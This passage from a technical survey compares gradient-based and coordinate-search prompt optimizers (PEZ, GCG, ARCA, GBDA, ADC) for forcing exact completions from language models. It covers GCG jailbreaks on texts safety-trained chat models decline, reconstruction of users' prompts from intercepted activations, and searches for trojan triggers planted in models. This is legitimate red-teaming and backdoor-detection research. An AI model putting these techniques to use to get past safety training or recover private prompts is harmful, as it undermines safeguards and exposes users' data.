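| EGD | 0.655 | 0.238 | 0.107 |
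| Gradient descent on softmax scores | 0.560 | 0.271 | 0.169 |

The table doesn't show which rule is faster, because a learning rate that suits one may not suit another. It does show that EGD leaves every token with some weight. *Notes on Latent Structure Models and SPIGOT* (2019) explains that EGD weights always stay strictly positive, and that one EGD step equals a softmax of shifted scores. The shift is the slope term $\eta s_j$, without the factor $w_j$ that makes softmax gradients vanish.

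A token with very little weight can therefore recover under EGD, but only gradually. If its weight is a millionth of the leading token's and its slope is better by 1, the two weights are equal after 138 steps at a learning rate of 0.1. PGD could make the same switch in a few steps with a high enough learning rate.

EGD's weights never reach zero, so its solution is always a mixture of tokens, and Biswas and colleagues need another way to push it toward a single token at each position. They tried the entropy projection from PGD, but the relaxation error remained large. PGD's code wasn't public, so they had to write their own version, and a better-tuned one might have done better. They replaced the projection with two loss terms, one based on the entropy of the weights and the other equal to the negative logarithm of the largest weight at each position. The strength of both terms grows from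 0.00001 to 0.001 during the run.

At that strength, the terms are too weak to matter until the target loss is small. If the largest weight is 0.5 at all 20 positions, the second term adds only about 0.014. The formula also appears to have a sign error, because the printed entropy term rewards spread-out weights and the two terms together never favor a one-hot position over a mixture. But Biswas and colleagues' plots show the largest weights growing substantially when they add the terms, so their code may use the opposite sign.

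They also prove that plain EGD converges to a critical point, where the gradient is zero, if the loss is smooth and the learning rate is small enough. But the theorem doesn't cover the version they ran, which uses Adam. It also concerns only the relaxed loss, so an optimizer can still converge to a mixture that no hard prompt matches.

### Penalties that pull free vectors toward tokens

*Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models Using Regularized Relaxation* (2024) keeps the free vectors and runs gradient descent on them with an added L2 regularization term, a squared penalty meant to keep them close to real embeddings. After the run, it replaces each vector with the token whose embedding is at the smallest squared distance. Because it projects only once, at the end, only the penalty can keep the vectors close to real embeddings during the run.

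Qu and colleagues' method for recovering prompts includes a similar penalty, for which they give the formula. They add

$$\lambda \sum_i \min_t \lVert v_i - e_t \rVert^2$$

to the loss, so each vector is drawn toward whichever token is currently nearest. They also clip every coordinate to the range found in the embedding matrix.

How far such a penalty moves a vector depends on the curvature of the loss. If the loss rises as $\tfrac12 h x^2$ with distance $x$ from the optimum, and a token lies at distance $d$, the vector settles at

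$$x = \frac{2\lambda}{h + 2\lambda}\, d.$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, the vector moves 17% of the way to the token in a flat direction with a curvature of 1, but only 0.2% of the way in a steep direction with a curvature of 100. The penalty therefore moves the vector mainly in directions where projection would have done little harm, and leaves most of the distance in directions where it would do more. A much larger $\lambda$ would close the distance in both, but would make the target completion less likely. Qu and colleagues found that recovery improved as $\lambda$ rose from zero and then got worse. They suspect that a strong penalty traps the search early in a poor solution.

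The formula assumes the loss has a single minimum, but a real loss has many. The penalty may help mainly by guiding the search toward a minimum near real tokens.

### Choosing tokens by their loss

Qu and colleagues also improve the final step, from vectors to tokens. They study collaborative inference, in which several participants each run some of a model's layers and pass the activations on to the next. A participant who records the incoming activations $A$ can try to reconstruct the user's prompt from them. The method first optimizes free vectors until the earlier layers $F$ produce activations close to $A$, with the penalty above. It then picks the tokens from left to right:

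1. At position $j$, list the 10 tokens whose embeddings are nearest to the optimized vector $v_j$.
2. Add the 10 tokens that a separate language model, Llama-7B, considers most likely to come next after the tokens recovered so far.
3. Run the layers on the recovered tokens followed by each candidate.
4. Keep the candidate whose activation at position $j$ is closest to the recorded $A_j$, and move to position $j+1$.

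The researchers compared this with plain nearest-token rounding on airline reviews, recovering prompts from activations after 60 layers of Llama 65B. The table gives the share of tokens recovered in the correct position.

| Optimization | Nearest-token rounding | Loss-guided rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Without the penalty | 38.5% | 65.1% |
| With the penalty | 54.9% | 88.4% |

Better rounding added 27 points without the penalty and 34 points with it. The gain was probably larger with the penalty because the penalty more often keeps the correct token among the ten nearest.

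Half the candidates came from a separate language model, Llama-7B, so the gain can't come entirely from the ten near neighbors. Results were worse when Qu and colleagues removed either source, and increasing either list from 10 to 20 candidates added almost nothing. Llama-7B is a good source of candidates for an airline review, but it would probably help less with the gibberish that often forces completions.

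Known activations are also a much easier target than a completion. A correct prompt is certain to exist, because the user typed one. In these models, the activation at position $j$ depends only on the tokens up to $j$, so each position can be checked against its own target before the later tokens are known. Qu and colleagues show that trying the entire vocabulary at each position in turn would recover the prompt perfectly. For a 100-token prompt and a 32,000-token vocabulary, that would take 3.2 million runs, while trying 20 candidates per position would take 2,000.

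A forced completion has none of these advantages. The loss can be computed only after the last prompt token, the best first token may depend on the fifteenth, and there may be no hard prompt that works. An optimizer could still adapt the idea by fixing one position at a time, choosing the candidate token with the lowest target loss while the later positions keep their soft vectors. For a 15-token prompt with ten candidates per position, this takes 150 runs of the model. After each choice, gradient descent could readjust the remaining soft vectors to compensate for the error it introduced.

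In the earlier curvature example, loss-guided rounding with two candidates would choose the token in the flat direction, which raises the loss by 0.5 instead of 4.5. But loss-guided rounding never revisits a choice. If the first token turns out to be wrong once the others are in place, correcting it requires swapping it for another real token and measuring the loss again, as coordinate search does. How the methods in this section compare with coordinate search depends heavily on their compute budgets.

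## How does coordinate search work without projection?

Coordinate search keeps the prompt as real tokens throughout, so there is no continuous vector to project. At each step it swaps one token for another and measures the target loss of the new prompt. A 20-token prompt with a vocabulary of 32,000 allows about 640,000 single swaps, and measuring each one requires running the model. Practical methods therefore use the gradient to guess which few hundred swaps are most likely to lower the loss, and measure only those.

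### Estimating every swap from one gradient

The guess goes back to *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017). It is the same first-order forecast that PEZ relies on. If $g_i$ is the gradient at position $i$, replacing token $a$ (with embedding $e_a$) by token $b$ (with embedding $e_b$) changes the loss by about

$$\Delta L \approx g_i\cdot(e_b - e_a) = g_i\cdot e_b - g_i\cdot e_a.$$

One forward and one backward pass are enough to compute all 640,000 estimates, as with weights over the vocabulary. The term $g_i\cdot e_a$ is the same for every replacement $b$ at position $i$, so it affects only comparisons between positions.

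Ebrahimi and colleagues used the estimate to find small typos that mislead a classifier, so they raised the loss instead of lowering it. Their tokens were single characters. In one example, changing the last letter of "mood" to a capital P switched the classifier's label for a news story about Soweto from "World" (57% confidence) to "Sci/Tech" (95%). They also made insertions and deletions, treating each as a series of character swaps.

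The estimate is linear around the current token, so it can be badly wrong for a distant token. For example, the current token might be at $(0,0)$, with a gradient of $(-4,-1)$ and a loss that curves by 10 in the first direction and by 1 in the second.

| Candidate | Embedding | Estimated change in loss | Real change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | (0.2, 0.1) | −0.90 | −0.70 |
| Y | (1.0, 0.5) | −4.50 | +0.63 |
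| Z | (0.5, 1.0) | −3.00 | −1.25 |

A method that relied on the estimate alone would pick Y and make the prompt worse. Measuring all three would take three more runs of the model and show that Z is best. Doubling the distance to a token doubles the predicted improvement but quadruples the curvature term that the prediction leaves out. The ranking therefore tends to favor distant tokens, where it is least reliable.

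### AutoPrompt and GCG

*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) uses the estimate only to shortlist replacement tokens. The method tests what a language model has learned by turning questions into fill-in-the-blank sentences and adding a few optimized tokens to each. At each step, it takes one of those tokens, lists the $k$ replacements with the best estimates, runs the model on each, and keeps the one that works best. The sentiment classification experiments used shortlists of 10 and 100. The best prompt for RoBERTa, "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", reached 91.4% accuracy, compared with 85.2% for a handwritten prompt.

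GCG, from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023), applies the same idea to all positions at once. Zou and colleagues built it to test whether safety training holds up against optimized prompts, but the algorithm works for any target completion. With their settings, it runs as follows:

1. Start with any 20 tokens, such as a row of exclamation marks.
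2. Run the model on the prompt and the target, and compute the gradient at every prompt position.
3. At each position, list the 256 tokens with the most negative gradient. This gives 5,120 possible swaps.
4. Make 512 copies of the prompt. In each copy, choose a random position and replace its token with a random one from that position's list.
5. Run the model on all 512 copies and measure each one's target loss.
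6. Keep the copy with the lowest loss and return to step 2, for 500 steps in total.

Other users divide the work differently. *Talking Nonsense* (2024) uses 256 copies and 1,000 steps, which comes to the same 256,000 measured prompts.

AutoPrompt picks a position at random before it measures the loss of any swap, whereas GCG compares swaps from across the prompt at each step. Suppose that only 3 of the 20 positions have a swap that would lower the loss. AutoPrompt would waste 17 of every 20 steps on average. GCG's 512 copies include about 26 swaps at each position, so it almost never overlooks a position entirely. However, it searches each position less thoroughly, because any particular swap on the lists has only about a 10% chance of being among the 512.

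Zou and colleagues called the change seemingly minor, but found that GCG beat AutoPrompt by a wide margin with the same number of candidates per step. Their comparison may exaggerate the margin a little. They gave both methods 512 candidates and lists of 256 tokens, but AutoPrompt changes only one position per step, which allows only 256 different swaps. If they applied the settings literally, at least half of AutoPrompt's candidates in each step were duplicates.

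### What the measurement buys

GCG uses the gradient only to propose token swaps, then runs the model on each candidate in a batch and picks the one with the lowest loss. A bad gradient estimate wastes one run of the model, because a better candidate in the same batch is chosen instead. PEZ also measures its loss on real tokens, but only after it has moved to a new prompt. In the earlier example where PEZ alternated between tokens A and B, a coordinate search would run the model on both and compare their losses.

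Every prompt that GCG accepts therefore has a known loss, and there is no discretization gap. The same run also shows whether there is an exact match, meaning that the target token is the most probable one at every position. As with PEZ, an auditor still has to check that the prompt's text tokenizes back to the same tokens.

### How good the shortlist is

*Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling* (2024) says that the gradient is not an accurate estimate of a candidate's loss. *ADAPT* (2026) tested how inaccurate it is on the related problem of finding prompts that strongly activate one internal feature of a language model. The tokens that the gradient ranked highest produced a disproportionate share of the real improvements, but improvements were spread almost evenly across the middle ranks, so the ranking there carried little information.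 The estimate also favored certain common tokens and ranked others too low that would have lowered the loss.

This suggests that a shortlist beats a random draw but misses many good swaps. Researchers have tried several remedies:

- Jones and colleagues average the estimate over several random tokens placed at the position, instead of taking it only at the current token. They conjecture that the average is less noisy and describes the loss better over long distances.
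- *GlitchMiner* (2024), which hunts for odd tokens that models handle badly, considers only a small neighborhood of tokens, where the straight-line estimate is more accurate. It can then do without a large batch, but a search confined to near neighbors would need many small moves to reach a distant token that works.
- *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* tests a random search that drops the gradient altogether. It draws replacement tokens at random, measures a batch of them and accepts the best.

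Random search saves very little computation, because computing the gradient is a tiny part of a GCG step. The gradient is worth computing if the shortlist of tokens it produces is even slightly better than a random one.

### Getting stuck

A search that changes one token at a time can reach a prompt that no single swap improves, even though changing two tokens together would. Suppose two positions can each hold token A or B, with these losses:

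| First token | Second token | Target loss |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 1.0 |
| B | A | 1.5 |
| A | B | 1.5 |
| B | B | 0.2 |

From A, A, either swap raises the loss, so a search that accepts only improvements stops at a loss of 1.0. Testing pairs of swaps would solve this case, but with 256 candidate tokens at each of 20 positions, there are about 12.5 million pairs to test, compared with 5,120 single swaps.

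GCG, as Zou and colleagues wrote it, accepts the best of the 512 copies even when it is worse than the current prompt. Here it would move to the prompt B, A, with a loss of 1.5, and could then reach a loss of 0.2. Because the loss can go up, GCG needs to keep a record of the best prompt, as PEZ does.

Some variants accept a swap only if it lowers the loss. *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (2024), which optimizes passages to fool a search system, measures the loss for a fixed number of top-ranked tokens at every position instead of a random sample. If none lowers the loss, it keeps the passage and tries the next group in the ranking. In *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026), a version of GCG stops as soon as no candidate lowers the loss. The vocabulary has only two tokens, and the method tests a flip only where the gradient favors it, so a run can stop at a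 prompt that one untested flip would improve.

Accepting worse prompts can also make GCG cycle through the same prompts. After a swap that makes the prompt worse, the best next move is often to undo it. With 20 positions, the reverse swap has about a 10% chance of being in the next batch, assuming it is on the candidate list, so the search usually doesn't return to the previous prompt. With two positions, there are only 512 possible swaps, and that chance rises to about 63%.

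### What a step costs

*Claudini* (2026), a study in which AI agents design new search methods of this kind, estimates that a forward pass takes 2 operations per parameter per token and a backward pass takes 4. The comparison below therefore counts each forward pass as 2 units and each backward pass as 4.

| One step of | Forward passes | Backward passes | Units |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 1 | 1 | 6 |
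| AutoPrompt with 100 candidates | 101 | 1 | 206 |
| GCG with 512 candidates | 513 | 1 | 1,030 |
| A search that measures all 640,000 single swaps | 640,000 | 0 | 1,280,000 |

One GCG step therefore takes about as much computation as 170 PEZ steps. For a model with 7 billion parameters, a 20-token prompt and a 10-token target, a PEZ step takes about 1.3 trillion operations and a GCG step about 216 trillion. Running the 512 candidates in parallel saves time but doesn't reduce the number of operations.

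A 3,000-step PEZ run, the length Wen and colleagues used for image prompts, takes as much computation as 17 or 18 GCG steps. GCG changes at most one token per step, so with that much computation it couldn't replace all 20 of its starting tokens. A 500-step GCG run takes as much computation as about 86,000 PEZ steps. Comparing the two methods at equal step counts therefore gives GCG far more computation.

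The 512 candidate runs account for over 99% of the work in a GCG step, so most of the possible savings are there. Probe sampling, for example, uses a smaller surrogate model to reduce the work of measuring candidates.

### When exhaustive search is possible

A search for the best one-token sequence doesn't need a gradient, because every token can be tested. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this with ten reward models, which score how much people would like a response and which developers use to train chatbots. They used each model to score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma.

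For a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, the best single token was "LOVE", which scored about 4.6. Scoring all 256,000 tokens takes 512,000 units, about the same as 500 steps of GCG at the same sequence length. An exhaustive search over two-token answers would need 66 billion runs, so Christian and colleagues switched to GCG, using the reward score instead of the target loss.

On the same model and question, GCG found answers of two or three tokens that scored 9.0 and 9.4, about twice the score of the best single token. The higher-scoring answer combined a pair of asterisks with "LIFE" and a period. Stringing together the best single tokens would have missed it, because they are mostly variants of "love", "wonder", "hope" and "joy". How a token scores alone is a poor guide to how it scores when combined with others, and the same is presumably true of tokens in a prompt.

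The researchers had to modify GCG to get these results. They report that the original version is prone to loops on sequences of two to five tokens, as expected from the arithmetic above, and that changes from a later variant, Faster-GCG, were especially important at these lengths. GCG also never adds or removes tokens, so they had to choose the length of each answer in advance.

The single-token ranking is certain to contain the best single-token answer. The GCG results show only that scores of 9.0 and 9.4 are possible, so a better short answer may exist. An auditor can check a prompt in a similarly exhaustive way by holding all but one position fixed and measuring the target loss for every token there. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, this takes about as much computation as 62 GCG steps, and the auditor learns whether the best replacement was on the gradient's shortlist.

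## How often does a projected prompt force the exact completion?

In the most direct test, PEZ forced none of 100 target texts on either of two models, while GCG, a coordinate search method, forced 88 on one and 57 on the other. Zou and colleagues ran this test in 2023, and the other tests comparing continuous methods with coordinate search on fixed targets date from 2023 or early 2024. Developers have since replaced all the models tested, so the success rates may not carry over to current ones. The continuous methods tested were PEZ, which projects at every step, and GBDA, which optimizes weights over the vocabulary. None of the tests optimized a soft prompt freely and projected it once at the end.

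### One hundred fixed texts

Zou and colleagues collected 500 short texts that a safety-trained chat model would normally decline to write, and used the first 100. The 500 texts are 3 to 44 tokens long, with a mean of 16. Each method had 500 steps to find a 20-token prompt, which made up the entire user message inside the model's usual chat formatting. A run succeeded only if the model produced the exact text.

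| Method | Exact matches, Vicuna-7B | Final loss, Vicuna-7B | Exact matches, Llama-2-7B-Chat | Final loss, Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 0% | 2.9 | 0% | 5.0 |
| PEZ | 0% | 2.3 | 0% | 4.5 |
| AutoPrompt | 25% | 0.5 | 3% | 0.9 |
| GCG | 88% | 0.1 | 57% | 0.3 |

The paper's text once gives 55% instead of 57% for GCG on Llama-2.

The losses are almost certainly means per token. If 2.3 were the total loss for a typical text, that text would have a probability of 10%, and PEZ would probably have forced at least a few of the 100. As means, the losses imply that a typical target token had a probability of about 0.10 on Vicuna (loss 2.3) and about 0.01 on Llama-2 (loss 4.5), so the average PEZ prompt was far from forcing its target. With no successes in 100 attempts, PEZ's true success rate on such texts could still be as high as 3%.

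The comparison was somewhat unfair to PEZ. Zou and colleagues optimized 16 PEZ prompts in parallel for each text and kept the best when the run ended. Counted as before, a PEZ step with 16 prompts takes 96 units of computation, while a GCG step takes 1,030, about 11 times as much. PEZ also ran for 500 steps, whereas Wen and colleagues used 3,000 for their image prompts. If Zou and colleagues compared only the final prompts, they may have discarded better ones from earlier steps, which the released PEZ code would have saved.

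These handicaps probably explain only part of the difference, given how far apart the losses are. They don't apply to AutoPrompt, which had the same number of steps and candidates as GCG and still forced far fewer texts.

The models' safety training also affects the results. Every method succeeded less often on Llama-2-7B-Chat than on Vicuna, so a low score partly reflects how strongly a model is trained against producing the text. An auditor might have more success with each of the four methods when the target is a harmless sentence.

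### Why a near miss counts as a complete failure

A prompt forces a completion only if the right token is the model's top choice at every position. If each position is right with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of an exact match is pⁿ for a completion of n tokens.

| Chance of the right token at each position | 3-token text | 16-token text | 44-token text |
|---|---|---|---|
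| 80% | 51% | 2.8% | 0.005% |
| 95% | 86% | 44% | 10% |
| 99% | 97% | 85% | 64% |

Under this rough model, if every text had 16 tokens, GCG's 88% exact-match rate on Vicuna would mean that it got 99.2% of positions right, and AutoPrompt's 25% would mean 91.7%. Real positions aren't independent and the texts vary in length, but small differences in per-token accuracy do grow into large differences in exact matches.

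A prompt can go from failing to succeeding with very little change in the loss. If the target token at one position has a probability of 0.49 and the only other likely token has 0.51, greedy decoding picks the other token. Swapping the two probabilities lowers the total loss by only 0.04, or 0.0025 per token over 16 tokens, but could be enough to make the prompt force the exact completion.

Large improvements in loss can also leave the match rate almost unchanged. On Llama-2, AutoPrompt's mean loss was 0.9, compared with 4.5 for PEZ, but AutoPrompt forced only three of 100 texts. GCG forced more than half of them, although its mean loss of 0.3 was about seven times the level that guarantees an exact match on a 16-token text. A text can match exactly at a loss above that level, and the mean also includes the texts on which GCG failed.

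An optimizer that minimizes the mean loss can therefore waste effort on tokens that are already the top choice. Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, describe an objective that concentrates on the least likely target token instead. If $\ell_i$ is the loss of the $i$-th target token, they minimize the "mellowmax",

$$\mathrm{mm}_\omega(\ell_1,\dots,\ell_n) = \frac{1}{\omega}\ln\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{\omega \ell_i}\Big).$$

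This is close to the ordinary mean when $\omega$ is near zero and approaches the largest single loss as $\omega$ grows. The two invented prompts below show the difference on a 16-token target.

| Probabilities of the target tokens | Mean loss | Mellowmax, $\omega = 5$ | Exact match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifteen at 0.99; one at 0.30, with a rival token at 0.60 | 0.085 | 0.66 | No |
| 0.70 each | 0.357 | 0.357 | Yes |

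A search guided by the mean would keep the prompt that fails, and switching to the mellowmax would make it keep the one that works. This depends on $\omega$, since at $\omega = 1$ the mellowmax would still give the failing prompt the better score. Straznickas and colleagues report that the mellowmax objective greatly improved their version of GCG.

### Targets of one to three tokens

GBDA nearly always failed to produce exact matches even on very short targets, which should be easier. Jones and colleagues compared it with AutoPrompt and their own coordinate search, ARCA (Autoregressive Randomized Coordinate Ascent). ARCA works through the prompt one position at a time and ranks replacement tokens by the averaged gradient estimate described earlier. They tested the methods on GPT-2 Large and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, neither of which had safety training.

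The targets came from online comments that at least half of the annotators had rated toxic. There were 68 targets of one token, 332 of two and 592 of three. For each target, Jones and colleagues tried prompts of two to eight tokens and ran every method five times. They banned prompts that shared a token with the target or contained close variants of its words.

ARCA nearly always had the highest success rate, and its relative advantage was greatest on longer targets. On three-token targets, every method succeeded less than half the time, and GBDA succeeded less than 1% of the time with GPT-2. On GPT-J, GBDA found few if any working prompts at any target length.

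Some of the targets may be impossible to force, so Jones and colleagues also calculated success rates over only the targets for which at least one run of any method had found a prompt. For three-token targets on GPT-2, these rates were 58% for ARCA, 29% for AutoPrompt and 4% for GBDA. They probably overestimate how often each method finds a prompt when one exists, because they leave out targets that have a working prompt but for which all three methods failed to find one.

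In a second test, the targets were the names of the 100 US senators in office in October 2022. Jones and colleagues first allowed any tokens in the prompt, then allowed only lowercase ones because many of the nonsensical solutions were lists of capitalized words. For GPT-2, ARCA found the prompt "Florida governor", which the model completed with "Rick Scott", who was a senator by then.

| Method | GPT-2, any tokens | GPT-2, lowercase only | GPT-J, any tokens | GPT-J, lowercase only |
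|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARCA | 72% | 55% | 58% | 41% |
| AutoPrompt | 58% | 30% | 50% | 26% |
| GBDA | 5% at most | 5% at most | 5% at most | 5% at most |

Names are probably easier to force than their token counts suggest. Once the model has produced a senator's first name in a political context, the surname often follows without further help from the prompt.

Lack of computation doesn't explain GBDA's failure, since Jones and colleagues ran eight copies of it in parallel to make its computation comparable to ARCA's. A GBDA run took 20.4 seconds, while ARCA needed 11.5 seconds on average to find a working prompt for a three-token target. But they tested only the most probable token at each position, and drawing many samples, as Guo and colleagues did, might have raised GBDA's score.

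### Targets that some prompt is known to force

When a search fails, either the method was too weak or no working prompt exists. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, removed the second possibility by finding the working prompts first and choosing the targets afterwards. They built their tests on GPT-2 as follows:

1. Take a passage from Wikipedia.
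2. Put every possible sequence of $N$ tokens in front of it, or a million random ones if there are too many, and record what the model produces next each time.
3. Keep the passage if the output is nearly always the same but occasionally different.
4. Make the rarest output the target, and ask each method for $N$ tokens that produce it when placed before the passage.

For example, the model nearly always continues "Barack" with "Obama". But if "The first name [" comes before "Barack", the model will probably close the bracket instead. So a prompt that forces the closing bracket certainly exists, but it is hard for an optimizer to find.

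Carlini and colleagues fixed the rarity of the targets at one in a million and let the methods control 2, 5, 10 or 20 tokens. They also gave each method more tokens than the known solution needed. The table shows the share of tests passed, averaged over eight sets.

| Tokens allowed, compared with the known solution | GBDA | ARCA |
|---|---|---|
| Same number | 3.1% | 11.1% |
| 2 times as many | 6.2% | 14.6% |
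| 5 times as many | 8.8% | 25.8% |
| 10 times as many | 9.5% | 30.6% |

Brute force scores 100% because it produced the tests. GBDA missed about 97% of the prompts known to exist, and ARCA missed 89%. Even with ten times as many tokens, both methods failed most of the time.

A pass rate of 11% is still much better than guessing if ARCA ran with Jones and colleagues' settings. For a ten-token prompt, those settings allow at most 16,000 measured prompts (50 rounds with 32 candidates at each position). The same number of random guesses would find a one-in-a-million prompt only 1.6% of the time. But this comparison depends heavily on the budget. In *GPT, But Backwards*, ARCA had about 490,700 forward passes per run, and that many random guesses would find a one-in-a-million prompt 39% of the time.

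The tests are also harder than those of Jones and colleagues because a fixed passage separates the optimized tokens from the output. In a separate experiment on LLaMA, Carlini and colleagues had ARCA optimize 30 tokens to elicit a specified phrase of one to three tokens. ARCA succeeded 61% of the time when its tokens came after the user's question and 2% when they came before it.

Carlini and colleagues did not test PEZ, and their paper appeared a month before GCG. They conjectured that a stronger text optimizer might succeed on chat models where ARCA and GBDA had failed. GCG's results on Vicuna and Llama-2 confirmed this conjecture.

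### Forcing a text and finding the planted trigger

The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge at the NeurIPS machine learning conference separately measured how well methods could force a known text and how well they could find the prompt planted to produce it. The organizers took Pythia language models with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters and trained 1,000 hidden triggers into each model, with ten triggers for each of 100 target texts. Participants received all the targets, but the triggers for only 20 of them. On the competition's CodaLab page, the organizers asked for 20 guesses, each 5 to 50 tokens long, for every remaining target.

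Both measures use BLEU, which scores the overlap in words and short word sequences between two texts from 0 to 1. The forcing score compares the model's greedy output with the target text. The recall score compares each planted trigger with the closest guess.

The forcing score is more lenient than exact match because it gives partial credit. If one word in the middle of a ten-word target is wrong, BLEU is about 0.66. If the first four words are right and the rest are wrong, BLEU is about 0.26. Both outputs would score zero under exact match.

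Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024) list the scores of several methods in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*. UAT (Universal Adversarial Triggers) is a coordinate search from 2019.

| Entry | Forcing score | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 0.052 | 0.105 |
| GBDA | 0.056 | 0.116 |
| UAT | 0.030 | 0.131 |
| GCG, from its public code | 0.068 | 0.109 |
| ARCA, from its public code | 0.358 | 0.077 |
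| GCG, winning team | 0.987 | 0.167 |

PEZ scored close to zero on forcing, even with partial credit. GCG's public code did little better, but the winning team's version of GCG scored more than 14 times as high. Straznickas and colleagues, who won on the smaller model, report that the organizers had trained the models to stop PEZ, GCG and similar methods from finding triggers easily, which partly explains the low scores. Most participants got past this defense. Maloyan and colleagues report that even simple evolutionary searches, which use no gradients, could force the targets.

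Besides changing the objective, Straznickas and colleagues tuned GCG's settings, which cut the average time to force a text from 120 to 17 seconds on one GPU. The rules capped the running time at two GPU-days, or 108 seconds for each of 1,600 guesses, so GCG at its original speed could not have produced a full set in time.

They also found that a search converged much faster, sometimes in one to three steps, if it started from a known trigger for an unrelated target. This presumably works only because the organizers had planted all the triggers in the same model, so it would be of little use on an ordinary model. The table has no PEZ entry with comparable tuning, and a tuned PEZ might have scored well above 0.052.

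Even the winning prompts were sensitive to tiny numerical differences. Straznickas and colleagues forced every target on their own machine but scored 97% and 98% on the leaderboards. They had searched with 16-bit numbers, and a different batch size changed the rounding enough to make some prompts fail. Rounding can do this only when the target token and another token have almost the same score, which the loss does not reveal. Participants could filter out these prompts by rerunning each one under the conditions of the final test and discarding any that failed.

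Nobody found the planted triggers. The highest recall was about 0.17, but sentences drawn at random from text similar to the known triggers would score 0.14 to 0.17. They share some words with the real triggers by chance. PEZ and GBDA scored below that range, probably because their prompts contain fewer ordinary phrases.

Searches that minimize the target loss usually did not stop at the planted triggers, because other prompts had lower losses. When Straznickas and colleagues started GCG at the planted triggers, it stayed at only about 33% of them in the smaller model and 5.5% in the model from the competition's practice phase. Fifty GCG steps from a planted trigger lowered the loss by about 30% in the final model and by 70% in the practice model.

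## Does coordinate search still win when every method gets the same compute?

Coordinate search still beats PEZ and GBDA by a wide margin when every method uses the same number of arithmetic operations, but it no longer beats every continuous method. One benchmark also includes projected gradient descent (PGD) and ADC, two methods from 2024 that optimize weights over the vocabulary. Both tie with GCG, and the best optimizers in that benchmark are based on ADC.

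### Ten random tokens

The benchmark comes from *Claudini*. The researchers made each target by drawing ten tokens at random from the model's vocabulary, leaving out control tokens and sequences that change when decoded and tokenized again. Each method had $10^{17}$ operations to find a 15-token prompt for that target, and the model received no other text. The researchers tested 33 published methods on five models with roughly 2 to 8 billion parameters.

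Random targets are harder to force than sentences. A prompt that makes a model produce the first half of a sentence often makes the second half likely too, but in a random sequence the tenth token is as hard to predict as the first. The researchers also removed components that some methods included for particular kinds of target, so every method minimized the same target loss.

The fixed budget gives PEZ far more steps than it had in the 2023 test by Zou and colleagues. With a 15-token prompt, a 10-token target and a model with 7 billion parameters, GCG with its usual 512 candidates can take about 550 steps, close to the 500 it had in 2023. A single PEZ run can take about 95,000 steps instead of 500, so a short run can no longer explain a loss by PEZ.

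The table gives the average loss on targets that nobody had used to develop or tune a method. The "uniform guess" column is the loss of a model that gives every token the same probability. This loss is the natural logarithm of the vocabulary size, which is about 152,000 tokens for Qwen-2.5, 32,000 for Llama-2, 256,000 for the two Gemma models and 128,000 for Llama-3.

| Model | Uniform guess | PEZ | GBDA | GCG | PGD | ADC |
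|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 11.93 | 11.98 | 11.17 | 7.62 | 7.12 | 8.62 |
| Llama-2-7B | 10.37 | 10.86 | 12.15 | 4.15 | 3.54 | 6.63 |
| Gemma-7B | 12.45 | 17.12 | 13.36 | 5.04 | 6.04 | 4.25 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 12.45 | 3.66 | 7.08 | 1.78 | 1.88 | 0.27 |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.76 | 12.45 | 11.31 | 3.55 | 3.64 | 2.57 |
| Average | 11.79 | 11.21 | 11.01 | 4.43 | 4.44 | 4.47 |

These figures must be means per token, although the paper defines its loss as a sum over the target. If they were totals for ten tokens, PEZ's loss of 11.21 would mean it gave each random token a probability of about 33% on average, and the worst of the 33 methods, with an average loss of 17.77, would have given each about 17%. A weak search could not do that with tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 32,000 or more. The pseudocode for one of the paper's own optimizers also averages the loss over the target tokens.

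### PEZ against a uniform guess

PEZ does no better than a uniform guess on four of the five models. On Qwen-2.5 it practically matches the uniform guess. On Gemma-7B its loss is 4.67 nats per token higher, so a typical target token is about a hundred times less likely than under a uniform guess.

A loss above the uniform guess doesn't mean that PEZ made its prompt worse. Suppose the model gives token $t$ the probability $p_t$, and the target token is equally likely to be any of the $V$ tokens in the vocabulary. Then the expected loss satisfies

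$$\frac{1}{V}\sum_{t=1}^{V} -\ln p_t \;\ge\; \ln V,$$

with equality only when all the probabilities are the same. Any prompt chosen without regard to the target therefore has an expected loss of at least $\ln V$, and usually much more, because language models concentrate their probability on a few plausible tokens. PEZ probably did lower the loss from a worse starting point. But a prompt can reach $\ln V$ just by making the model very unsure of what comes next, and that doesn't bring the target any closer.

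Gemma-2-2B is the exception. PEZ has a loss of 3.66 there, lower than AutoPrompt's 6.47. A loss of 3.66 corresponds to a probability of about 2.6% for a typical target token. Most of the 33 methods had their lowest loss on this model. One reason may be that Gemma-2-2B has less than a third as many parameters as the 7-billion-parameter models, so the budget of $10^{17}$ operations allows about three and a half times as many steps.

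The methods that move furthest from the vocabulary during optimization did worst. The regularized relaxation described earlier, which optimizes free vectors with a penalty and projects them at the end, had an average loss of 16.48 and did worse than a uniform guess on all five models. It is the benchmark's closest match to optimizing a soft prompt freely and projecting it once. Only COLD-Attack, another continuous method, scored worse.

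### How far every method is from an exact match

GCG's average loss of 4.43 means that a typical target token has a probability of about 1.2%. That loss is more than sixty times the per-token loss of 0.069 that guarantees an exact match on a ten-token target. Even the best average in the benchmark, 1.85, corresponds to a probability of 16% for a typical token and about one in a hundred million for a typical ten-token target.

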